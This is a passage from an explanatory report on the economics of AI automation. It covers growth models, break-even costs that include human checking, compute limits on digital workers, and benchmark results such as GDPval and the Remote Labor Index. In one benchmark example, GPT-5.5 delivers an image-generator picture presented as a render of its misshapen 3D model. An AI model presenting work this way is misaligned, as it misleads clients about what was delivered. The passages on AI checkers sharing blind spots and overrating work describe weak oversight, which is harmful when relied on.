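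| Share of work automated | Limit on speed, 1/(1 − s) | Rise in output if nobody moves | Rise in output if everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The economy in the last column changes beyond recognition long before anyone crosses the general-capability threshold. In the column where nobody moves, most of the gain comes only once AI can do the last few tasks. Real workers fall between these two cases. A translator could learn to look after children within a year or so, but she couldn't retrain as a surgeon that quickly.

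Jones and Tonetti support their model with economic history. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. This implies that better machines helped mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. The figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, and because plausible changes to the elasticity change the result a lot.

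If the past pattern continues, income per person in the model is only 13% higher in 2060 than it would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. In both versions, growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

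In the slower version, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether people keep 3% of the tasks forever or eventually lose them all. We therefore can't tell from steady growth whether the last tasks are out of AI's reach. In an economy held back by weak links, growth might look ordinary until shortly before people lose the last tasks.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottleneck tasks, where the rewards would be greatest. The model also leaves out digital workers, which investors could multiply much faster than the human population grows. Adding directed research and digital workers would make the weak links disappear sooner. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is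 much easier than building a model that includes them.

### Why people might stay in the process

A firm may keep some people even if AI could replace them. According to Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, making an AI fairly accurate is often cheap, but removing the last errors costs far more. Once greater accuracy would cost more than the wages it saves, the firm does best to stop improving the AI and have people handle what it gets wrong. Li and colleagues expect this arrangement to be permanent for many tasks.

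They tested the idea on 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting a product for damage. They asked thousands of workers and experts how accurate each task has to be, then compared the cost of training an AI to that standard with the wages it would save. For individual firms, it was worthwhile to automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation.

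But the result changes if one supplier serves every firm that needs a task done and spreads development costs among them. Li and colleagues find that far more automation is then worth the cost, and that AI usually does the large majority of each task it takes on. A project past the threshold would be this kind of supplier, so the 11% figure is of little use in judging it. The small share left to people would still limit the speed of the work. If people still have to do 5% of the original hours, the work can't go more than 20 times as fast.

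Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, AI gets better at a task by learning from data the economy produces as it does that task. Automation can be quick at first, but the share of tasks that people do then shrinks more and more slowly. If this share falls in inverse proportion to time, getting from 10% to 1% takes nine times as long as it took to reach 10%. AI could do the last tasks, but people keep them because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

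This slow decline rests on the assumption that the economy has a fixed amount of capital, which includes machines and computing power. When Farboodi and colleagues let people invest in more capital, growth explodes within a finite time. The last human tasks are therefore safest when computing power is scarce.

People seem most likely to keep the task of checking AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of getting AI to do something will keep falling, but the cost of checking it depends on human time. The first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds, but a plan for a new factory takes much longer to check. If checking a piece of work takes 5% as long as doing it by hand did, AI can't make the process more than 20 times as fast.

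How much this limit matters depends on how much harder checking gets as AI takes on larger jobs. Demirer and colleagues assume that a report takes no longer to check when the AI has also collected the data, so one check can cover a great deal of work. Catalini and colleagues expect long, complicated work to become so hard to check that people can no longer keep up. Both could be right about different jobs. Someone can test whether a program sorts a list correctly without reading the code, but may need years to find out whether a pension fund's investment strategy was sound.

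Firms could also have an AI do the checking, or skip it. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI may have the same blind spots as the one it checks. They also expect firms to be tempted to use unchecked work, because the firm gets the benefit while others bear much of any harm. Measured output would then rise while hidden faults accumulated. Checking is a strict limit only where customers, insurers or the law require it.

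### When the last person leaves

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed the possible jump at 100% automation in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He imagined a large task such as AI research, in which machines do a growing share, s, of the work and a fixed number of people do the rest. Output is then proportional to 1/(1 − s), so it rises steeply as the people's share approaches zero.

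Christiano wrote that he had once found this argument convincing but had come to doubt it. The formula implies that machines working alone would go from producing nothing to producing an enormous amount as soon as they could do the last part. He thought the first machines able to do the whole task would do it very badly. Until then, people would make up for the machines' weaknesses, but their help would matter less as the machines improved, and it would add only a little by the time people left.

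The consultant's report illustrates his point. She stays until machines can do her last task with a quality of 9, the best she can manage in a full day. The report is then worth 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 with or without her, but further improvements in the machines raise its value 50% faster than before. Jones and Tonetti get the same result for gradual automation in general. Firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises later, because machines usually improve faster than people do.

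The simple formula produces a sudden jump in speed because it assumes that AI does every task instantly as soon as it can do it at all. If AI at first needs many attempts or a lot of computing power for the last task, the process speeds up gradually.

Steady progress can also bring a sudden gain when it crosses what AI Impacts calls a payoff threshold. Boats might improve a little every year, but at some point they become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts argues, however, that people who expect a large reward will work towards it in advance. Suppose a gun that fires bullets at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times more useful than one just below that speed. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to build it, so despite the gun's much greater usefulness, neither the maker nor the buyer would see a huge jump in value for money.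 AI Impacts says that nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they brought a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously per dollar.

This reply holds only if developers know roughly where the threshold is and can reach it by spending more. If nobody knows where it is, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, nobody can spend the right amount in advance. Even if the reply is correct, ability could still jump. AI Impacts itself notes that the speed of guns may jump even when their value for money doesn't. In AI, a project might spend nearly everything it expects to earn on reaching the threshold first. It would then have a far better system than before, but little profit with which to take over the economy.

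A leap is most likely when AI is already much faster or better than the person it replaces. This could happen if a government repeals a law that kept requiring a human signature for years after the human had stopped adding anything. It could also happen if quality is the only obstacle. For example, a system might write a legal opinion in ten seconds but get it wrong too often to use. One more improvement in accuracy could then cut a two-week wait to almost nothing.

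The transition should be smoother if AI's first acceptable work is slow and expensive, if workers can easily move to tasks AI can't yet do, and if developers can predict which tasks will be bottlenecks. How smooth it is also depends on how many processes lose their last human worker at the same time. If a bank replaces its last loan officer three years before a hospital replaces its last radiologist, each could change suddenly while total economic output rises steadily. Total output would jump only if the same missing ability were holding back most industries and AI gained it everywhere at about the same time.

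## When AI labour is cheaper than a person, and how much of it there can be

Even an AI that can do every task will replace people only where its work costs less than theirs. Whether its work costs less depends on how reliable the AI is and how much compute is available.

### The break-even point

Suppose an AI attempts a task, someone checks the result, and the AI tries again whenever the result is wrong. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the AI needs 1/p attempts on average. It is then cheaper than a person when

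(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / p < wage cost of the task

Say a person costs $400 for the task, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking each attempt costs $50. An AI that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, which cost $140 including checks. One that succeeds 10% of the time needs ten, which cost $700. The AI and the person cost the same when the AI succeeds 17.5% of the time, so an AI that fails four times out of five can still be cheaper.

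In this example, most of the cost is checking. The AI with a 50% success rate would still cost $100 per task if compute were free, but only $40 if checks were free. Cheaper compute therefore can't make AI labour nearly free as long as people have to check it.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one less likely to succeed. But an AI may fail at a task for the same reason every time. Suppose it always succeeds at half of a firm's tasks and never at the other half, and nobody knows in advance which are which. The firm should then let the AI try each task once and give the failures to a person, which costs an average of $270 per task rather than $140. The break-even point is still 17.5%, because a $70 attempt is worth making whenever it has at least that chance of saving $400.

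The formula also assumes that checks catch every mistake. If checks miss one in ten of the AI's mistakes, each missed mistake does $2,000 of damage, and the person never makes such mistakes, the AI has to succeed about 41% of the time to break even. Far fewer AIs would break even in work where errors are expensive and hard to see.

A task that passes the test by itself can fail it as part of a job. On a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell gave an example he had heard from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. She had to send him an email explaining an idea, then discuss it with him on a call. AI might have written the email better and faster, but she would have had to learn the terms it had chosen before the call, so it was quicker overall to write the email herself. An employer who wants to know whether AI saves money would have to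 apply the formula to the email and the call together.

### Token prices and task prices

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, this costs $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a programmer. These figures leave out the cost of checks and failed attempts. If each attempt costs $10, checking it takes $25 of a programmer's time and half the attempts succeed, the task costs $70 on average, about the same as having the programmer do it.

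A given level of AI ability has been getting cheaper, but estimates of how fast differ. *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI's summary of its research, reports that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. An older Epoch AI analysis of prices per token found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a fall of almost 32-fold a year for the stronger models and about 1.7-fold for the weakest.

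In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline. He collected the list prices that AI companies charged developers for text and code, and adjusted them for each model's ability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though anything from 10% to 59% fits the data. The average list price rose slightly over that time, so the adjusted price fell only because buyers got better models for similar money. In 2026 the adjusted price didn't fall at all.

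| Estimate | Fall in price per year | Time for a tenfold fall at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, stronger models | Almost 32-fold | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, fixed scores on five tests | 13-fold | 11 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, weakest models | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |
| Zhu, price per token adjusted for ability | 40% | 4.5 years |

The estimates differ partly because many of the faster ones follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's covers the whole market. But when Zhu followed only the cheapest of the more capable models, their prices still fell by just 37% to 57% a year, so the choice of tests and years probably matters too. Zhu's estimate also depends on how he measures ability. When he left out six tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the estimated fall shrank to about 29% a year and was no longer statistically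 distinguishable from zero.

An employer cares about the price of a finished task, which can move differently from the price of a token. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens per attempt, each attempt costs 50% more. The new model may still be cheaper per finished task if it succeeds more often. Suppose an attempt used to cost $20 and succeed 25% of the time, and now costs $30 and succeeds 50% of the time. If checking each attempt costs another $50, the average cost of a finished task falls from $280 to $160.

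Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task has fallen after adjusting for quality. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because he had token counts for only a few of the models in Epoch AI's data, and he applied counts from one point in 2026 to earlier months. But *The Price of Progress* gives a reason for caution. On some tests, a large part of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models, so a record score may be little evidence that AI has become a cheaper worker.

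The threshold claim depends heavily on this rate. Suppose the first system that can do some job needs compute that costs ten times the worker's wage. At Epoch AI's rate, the compute would cost the same as the worker within a year. At Zhu's rate, it would take more than four years, which would give rivals time to build a similar system before the first one makes any money in that job.

### Wages when compute is scarce

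Break-even calculations take the price of compute as given. But if AI could do every job, firms would want more compute, and its price would depend on what else they could do with it. Restrepo (2025) models such an economy in *We Won't be Missed*.

In his model, people and compute can both do any kind of work, and

work done = human labour + compute used / α

where α is the amount of compute needed to replace one person at that kind of work. If α is 5 for bookkeeping, five units of compute replace one bookkeeper. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for everything people do. It could still be enormous. He argues that even a therapist's human touch has some equivalent in compute, since a patient might prefer an AI that is available at any hour and has the skill of the world's best therapists.

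Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and doing science. Growth doesn't require more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and even academic economics.

He shows that if compute keeps growing, it eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people alone grew the food while compute did everything else. Food production would stay fixed as the rest of the economy expanded, and eventually moving some compute into farming would raise output more than leaving it where it was. Supplementary work may stay with people forever, because there may never be a good reason to spend compute on it.

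This seems to contradict comparative advantage, under which people and AI should each specialise. Restrepo answers that when one trading partner is much bigger than the other, the bigger one makes both goods, and its costs determine what each good is worth. That is why Ben could charge no more for his invoices than it would cost to have a copy of Ana do them.

In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage approaches the value of the compute needed to replace them. The wage is lower than that for supplementary work that stays with people, because otherwise the work would be worth automating.

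Suppose a drug company can use an hour on an AI chip either for drug research worth $30 or to do an hour of a receptionist's work. The AI is better than people at both jobs, but putting it on the front desk would mean giving up $30 of research, so the company would rather keep the receptionist and pay her $20 for the hour.

If the company gets so many chips that an extra chip-hour is worth only $2, she can't earn more than $2 an hour. Better software can have the same effect. If a new model can do an hour of her work with a tenth of a chip-hour, a chip-hour worth $30 caps her wage at $3 an hour. Like Ben, she would still find work, but perhaps not at a wage she could live on.

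Restrepo is more optimistic about workers as a group. He argues that their total wages will be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old way of producing things, they would make as much as they did before AI. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes that the economy already uses everyone in the most productive way, so no such move can raise output, and wages can't be lower than before.

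The argument works only if the people in the zone have everything they need. A farmer there needs land and a baker needs power, and they might have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails in that case. He replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that total income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That rise would do little for a tenant who owns no land and has to pay the higher rent. Even where the argument holds, it applies only to total wages, so a surgeon could lose most of her income while others gain.

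A rise in total wages is also compatible with workers getting almost none of the economy's income. In the simplest version of the model, where all work is bottleneck work, their share approaches

H / (Q + H)

where Q is all the compute in the economy and H is the compute that would replace all the workers. Q keeps growing and H doesn't, so the share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, while all of today's computers together perform about 10^21. By that measure, they match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. In the long run, he suggests, total compute could reach 10^54, and people's share would be negligible.

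Pay can change gradually or suddenly, depending on what holds automation back. If firms have the software but too little compute, they replace workers as they get more chips, and wages change gradually. If they have plenty of compute but are waiting for the software, pay for a skill drops as soon as AI learns the last task that requires it. A surgeon might earn $300 an hour while nothing else can do her work, then $20 an hour as soon as AI can, if that is what the compute costs. A quick takeover of the economy by the first project past the threshold is plausible only if the project already has enough compute when it finishes the software.

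### Doubts about Restrepo's model

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo's model but doubt several of its assumptions. They don't think compute can replace people in every kind of work. Sports fans, for example, pay to see human struggle and achievement. Such exceptions matter to a claim about every job, although an economy could keep growing without automating them as long as AI did enough of the other work.

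Thompson and colleagues are much less sure than Restrepo that workers would gain. His guarantee compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation could make workers worse off. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI companies could become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth, whereas Restrepo assumes workers will be paid its full value.

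Restrepo also assumes that doubling both the number of people and the amount of compute would double output. Thompson and colleagues point out that the economy needs other inputs, such as rare earth minerals, which neither people nor AI can readily make. People's wants also change as they get richer, and some of what they want, such as status, is impossible to supply to everyone.

Their most important objection is that compute grows in the model without anyone having to pay for it, whereas real investors build data centres only if they expect a return. If AI costs far more than people at many tasks, and that cost falls slowly, it may never be worth building enough compute to automate those tasks. The economy could then settle into a state in which AI can do every job but people still do many of them.

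Whether AI labour becomes cheaper than a person depends partly on how much computing power chips deliver per dollar. Thompson and colleagues cite figures showing that this improved by 48% a year for ordinary processors from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have done better, and Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's recent GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016. Thompson and colleagues accept that such chips have kept improving for longer, but expect them to reach the same physical limits.

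They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, such as inspecting goods. People would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But as with the visual tasks that Li and colleagues studied, automation could pay off sooner if one general system served every firm.

### Physical work

Restrepo treats physical work like any other, with compute controlling the machines. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that physical work will need far more compute than mental work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as mathematics, are relatively easy to automate, while tasks people find easy, such as picking up an unfamiliar object, are very hard to automate.

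In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as replacing an hour of mental work, and the supply of compute grows by about 22% a year. AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In the 80 years between, people earn half of all income, because the example assumes that physical work always earns that share.

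These dates depend almost entirely on the numbers Bara chose. If compute doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink from 80 years to 23. If physical work also needed only a thousand times as much compute as mental work, the gap would shrink to 10 years. The existence of a gap is more convincing than its estimated length. A project could build a system that outperforms every office worker and still go years without enough compute to replace builders and nurses.

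Bara also considers a physical task that is essential to the economy but that no amount of compute can do. In that case, people keep a fixed share of income forever, however much compute there is. No project could then reach the general-capability threshold, although one could still earn a fortune from mental work.

### How many people one project could replace

In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its own hardware. A digital worker means enough AI to do as much as one person on tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI first estimated that OpenAI's models generate about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on both the company's chips and the number of messages people send to ChatGPT.

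Epoch AI then converted tokens into people in two ways:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, which makes roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens are equal to 80 million workers.
- On software tasks, GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. By this measure, 19 trillion tokens are equal to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

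Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is wide because nobody knows how much human work a token is worth, and the amount varies by task. GPT-5, for example, can translate a page with far fewer tokens than the number of thoughts a person would need. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain would have given an estimate of only about 100,000.

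Seven million is only about one in 400 of the world's more than three billion workers, though it is more than three times the staff of the largest employer. Even 300 million would be less than a tenth of the world's workers. If OpenAI had crossed the threshold in 2025 with a system that needed as much compute as GPT-5, it could not have taken over most of the world's jobs at any price.

The supply of compute has grown since then. Epoch AI later put OpenAI's data centres at the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips, up from 1.1 million in the earlier calculation. If nothing else changed, this would raise the estimate from 7 million to about 11 million workers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic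 would spend about $40 billion a year, which is less than a thousandth of what the world pays for human labour.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. An agent is an AI that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Agents can run around the clock, so one that matched a person's pace could do the work of about four full-time employees. At that rate, the chips could do the work of roughly 140 million to 720 million people.

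No single project has all the chips, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A project with a tenth of the world's AI chips could replace between 14 million and 72 million people, or at most about 2% of the world's workers, if it stopped using its chips for research and for training new models.

More efficient AI could change this quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips could run billions of agents if the agents used smaller, more efficient models whose parameters anyone can download. Those models aren't as good as the most advanced ones, but the comparison shows how much the number of workers depends on the compute each one needs.

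If a project could already replace 11 million people and its stock of chips doubled every year, roughly as OpenAI's spending on compute did in the year to mid-2025, it could replace three billion in about eight years. If the compute needed for each task also fell 13-fold every year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of costs, it would take less than two years. But that estimate may overstate the fall in compute, because prices can also fall for other reasons, such as competition. A system good enough to do any job may also need far more compute at first than GPT-5 did.

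AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, expects large gains in efficiency. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superhuman AI on 6% of its compute, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together, the copies could do as much thinking as 50 million people. If the company used all its compute, and the number of copies grew in proportion, they could match the thinking of 800 million people. Such a project would run short of compute for physical work long before it had taken every office job.

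For now, the shortage seems to be getting worse. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that in a shortage, the most advanced models would become more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones.

A project that crossed the threshold during such a shortage couldn't do every job at once, and it would earn the most by starting with the jobs that pay the most per unit of compute. If an hour of a lawyer's work costs a client $200 and takes two chip-hours to replace, the project can earn up to $100 per chip-hour. If an hour of a receptionist's work costs $20 and takes one chip-hour to replace, the project can earn at most $20 per chip-hour. It would replace the lawyer first, and the receptionist only once it had spare chips.

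## How current systems measure up against whole jobs

No AI system tested by late 2026 comes close to doing every job. On a test of complete freelance projects, the best system so far did about one in six well enough for a paying client. But on shorter office tasks, AI already matches or beats experienced professionals most of the time, and scores on both kinds of test are rising fast.

### Complete freelance projects

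Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI could do the kind of work that clients pay people to do. They collected 240 finished projects, most from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

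An AI gets the brief and the files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The AI's work passes if most of them think that it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap, and together accounted for 1.2% of what the freelancers had charged for the whole set. Across all the systems, nearly half of the AI work was poor and more than a third was incomplete. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next.

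The best score has since risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so today's best system may score higher.

Some of the increase probably comes from better working conditions. The first systems could spend up to $30 on each project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The limit is now $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The newer systems also had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised their drafts. An employer could provide all of this, so the new scores are a better guide to what AI can do, but comparing them with the old ones overstates how much the models themselves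 have improved. Because the test has only 240 projects, chance could also move Fable 5's score by four or five percentage points either way.

Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do every remote job. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work done in a team, such as project management. They also left out work whose results take a long time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

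### Office work with full instructions

AI does far better on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own jobs. The tasks call for documents, spreadsheets, slide decks and sometimes video or design files, and a typical one takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled work by the AI and a professional.

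In 2025, the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has an interest in a high score for its own product, but it also reports 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so GPT-5.5 isn't an isolated case. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run newer models on GDPval tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads. Its scores compare the models only with one another, so they don't measure how often Opus 5.5 would beat a professional.

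These percentages depend partly on taste. Two experts judging the same pair of results agreed only 71% of the time. Work that loses to a professional's can also still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. About 29% of their verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", so GPT-5's work was usable on roughly 80% of all tasks, though it beat the professional's on only 39%.

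About 3% of the failures, or nearly 2% of all tasks, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. An office that gave 50 tasks a week to GPT-5 would get about one such mistake each week, and someone would have to catch it.

GDPval also makes the work easier than it would be in an office, because the instructions contain everything the AI needs to know. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular figures in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Employees constantly have to work out such context. A manager may ask for "the usual report for Thursday" and expect an employee to know which report, who will read it and why last month's version caused trouble.

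The test leaves out tasks that require private data, a firm's own software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test of digital work. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but they think the tasks are so self-contained that even a high score wouldn't show that AI can do a digital profession from start to finish.

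### Why the same model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as a professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both tests compare its work with a professional's, so a stricter standard in the Remote Labor Index is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Length doesn't seem to be the main reason either, although the projects do take longer. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken freelancers longer. AI can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it still can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled professional would write down quickly.

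Length matters more in other kinds of work. On GDPval, AI's success rate was highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and it fell steadily as tasks got longer. In software, METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as long as METR's current tasks can reliably measure. An employer would usually want a success rate well above 50%, and the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are shorter. A long time horizon in software is also weak evidence about other work. Most Remote Labor Index projects took a freelancer less than 16 hours, and the best AI still failed more than 80% of them.

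The gap is more likely due to the different kinds of work in the two tests. GDPval consists largely of documents and spreadsheets, which AI can produce and check as text. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, architecture, animation and audio. To check and fix a 3D model, an AI has to open it in the right program, turn it around and notice what looks wrong. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures happened because the AI couldn't check its own work in this way.

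One client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures, so a builder could not have worked from either.

This project also shows why a set of connected files is harder to produce than a single document. The plan, the model and the pictures all have to describe the same room, so one bad file can make the others useless, as in Kremer's O-ring model. An AI with an 85% chance of getting each file right would get four such files right only about half the time, assuming independent errors.

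AI has been getting better at using ordinary software. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether it can carry out tasks on a computer as a person would, with a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scores 72.6% on the offline part of the test, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also takes about 40 minutes per task in simulations, down from 75. But the score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra may complete far fewer than 72.6% of them, and some work, such as a payroll run, has to be finished to be useful.

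Astra's other scores are just as uneven. By OpenAI's figures, it gets 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. The AutomationBench score is still more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%, so a weakness in one model may not last long.

### What checking does to the cost

An AI attempt at an office task costs very little compared with a person's time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a GDPval task takes a professional 404 minutes and costs $361 in wages. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, so an attempt took under five minutes and cost less than a dollar.

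Nearly all of that advantage disappears once someone has to check the work. An expert took 109 minutes on average to review one result, at a cost of $86. If she lets GPT-5 try once, reviews the result, and does the task herself whenever it isn't better than her own work would be, she finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI, and the work costs about 15% less. With the older GPT-4o, she would have been slower than working alone.

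The calculation understates the time GPT-5 saves because an expert would often correct an acceptable draft instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which makes GPT-5 look more useful than it is. Better models would increase the speedup considerably. If an AI's work were good enough 85% of the time and reviews still took 109 minutes, the expert would work about 2.3 times as fast as she would alone. With an AI that never failed, she would still work only about 3.6 times as fast, unless she checked its work more quickly or stopped checking.

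Firms could save that time by having another AI do the checking, but AI is still a poor judge of complicated work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. AI critics that reviewed drafts also helped the systems improve their work, so an AI can be useful as an editor before it is reliable enough to approve the final version.

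It is less clear whether AI saves money on freelance projects. The average project is worth about $630. If Fable 5 succeeds 15.8% of the time and a freelancer does the projects it fails, using it saves money only if each attempt, including the check, costs less than about $100. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, though most projects probably cost less. If AI still succeeds mainly at the cheaper projects, as it did in 2025, the break-even cost is nearer $50. A client who knows which projects AI is good at can do much better than this average, for example by using AI for sound effects but hiring a freelancer for architecture.

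### How quickly employers put AI to work

The tests provide little evidence about the speed condition, because the researchers had already collected the files and written the instructions, which a firm would have to do itself.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, reaching about 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Its value to US consumers, beyond what they pay for it, reached an estimated $172 billion a year by early 2026. At work, 74% of employees worldwide use an AI assistant, up from 64% in 2025, according to Portfolio's *Kudarcot vallanak az irodai munkát előnyben részesítő cégek* (2026), another Hungarian news report.

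But an employee who asks a chatbot to improve an email keeps her job, and her employer doesn't have to reorganise anything. Portfolio also reports that workers save 20% more time at firms that have successfully built AI into their daily routines than at firms that did so less successfully. So the benefit of even an assistant depends on how the firm sets it up. A system that replaced the employee would need more setup, including access to her files and authority to make her decisions.

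AI now meets some of the four conditions for some kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Quality | Cost, including checks | Speed of setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents with full instructions | Usually at least as good as a professional's | Usually cheaper | Fast for an assistant, unclear for a replacement |
| Freelance design, video and similar projects | Good enough about one time in six | Cheaper only for well-chosen projects | Unclear |
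| Long tasks in ordinary office software | Often incomplete | Unclear | Unclear |
| Work with clients and colleagues | Outside both tests | Outside both tests | Outside both tests |
| Physical work | Outside both tests | Outside both tests | Outside both tests |

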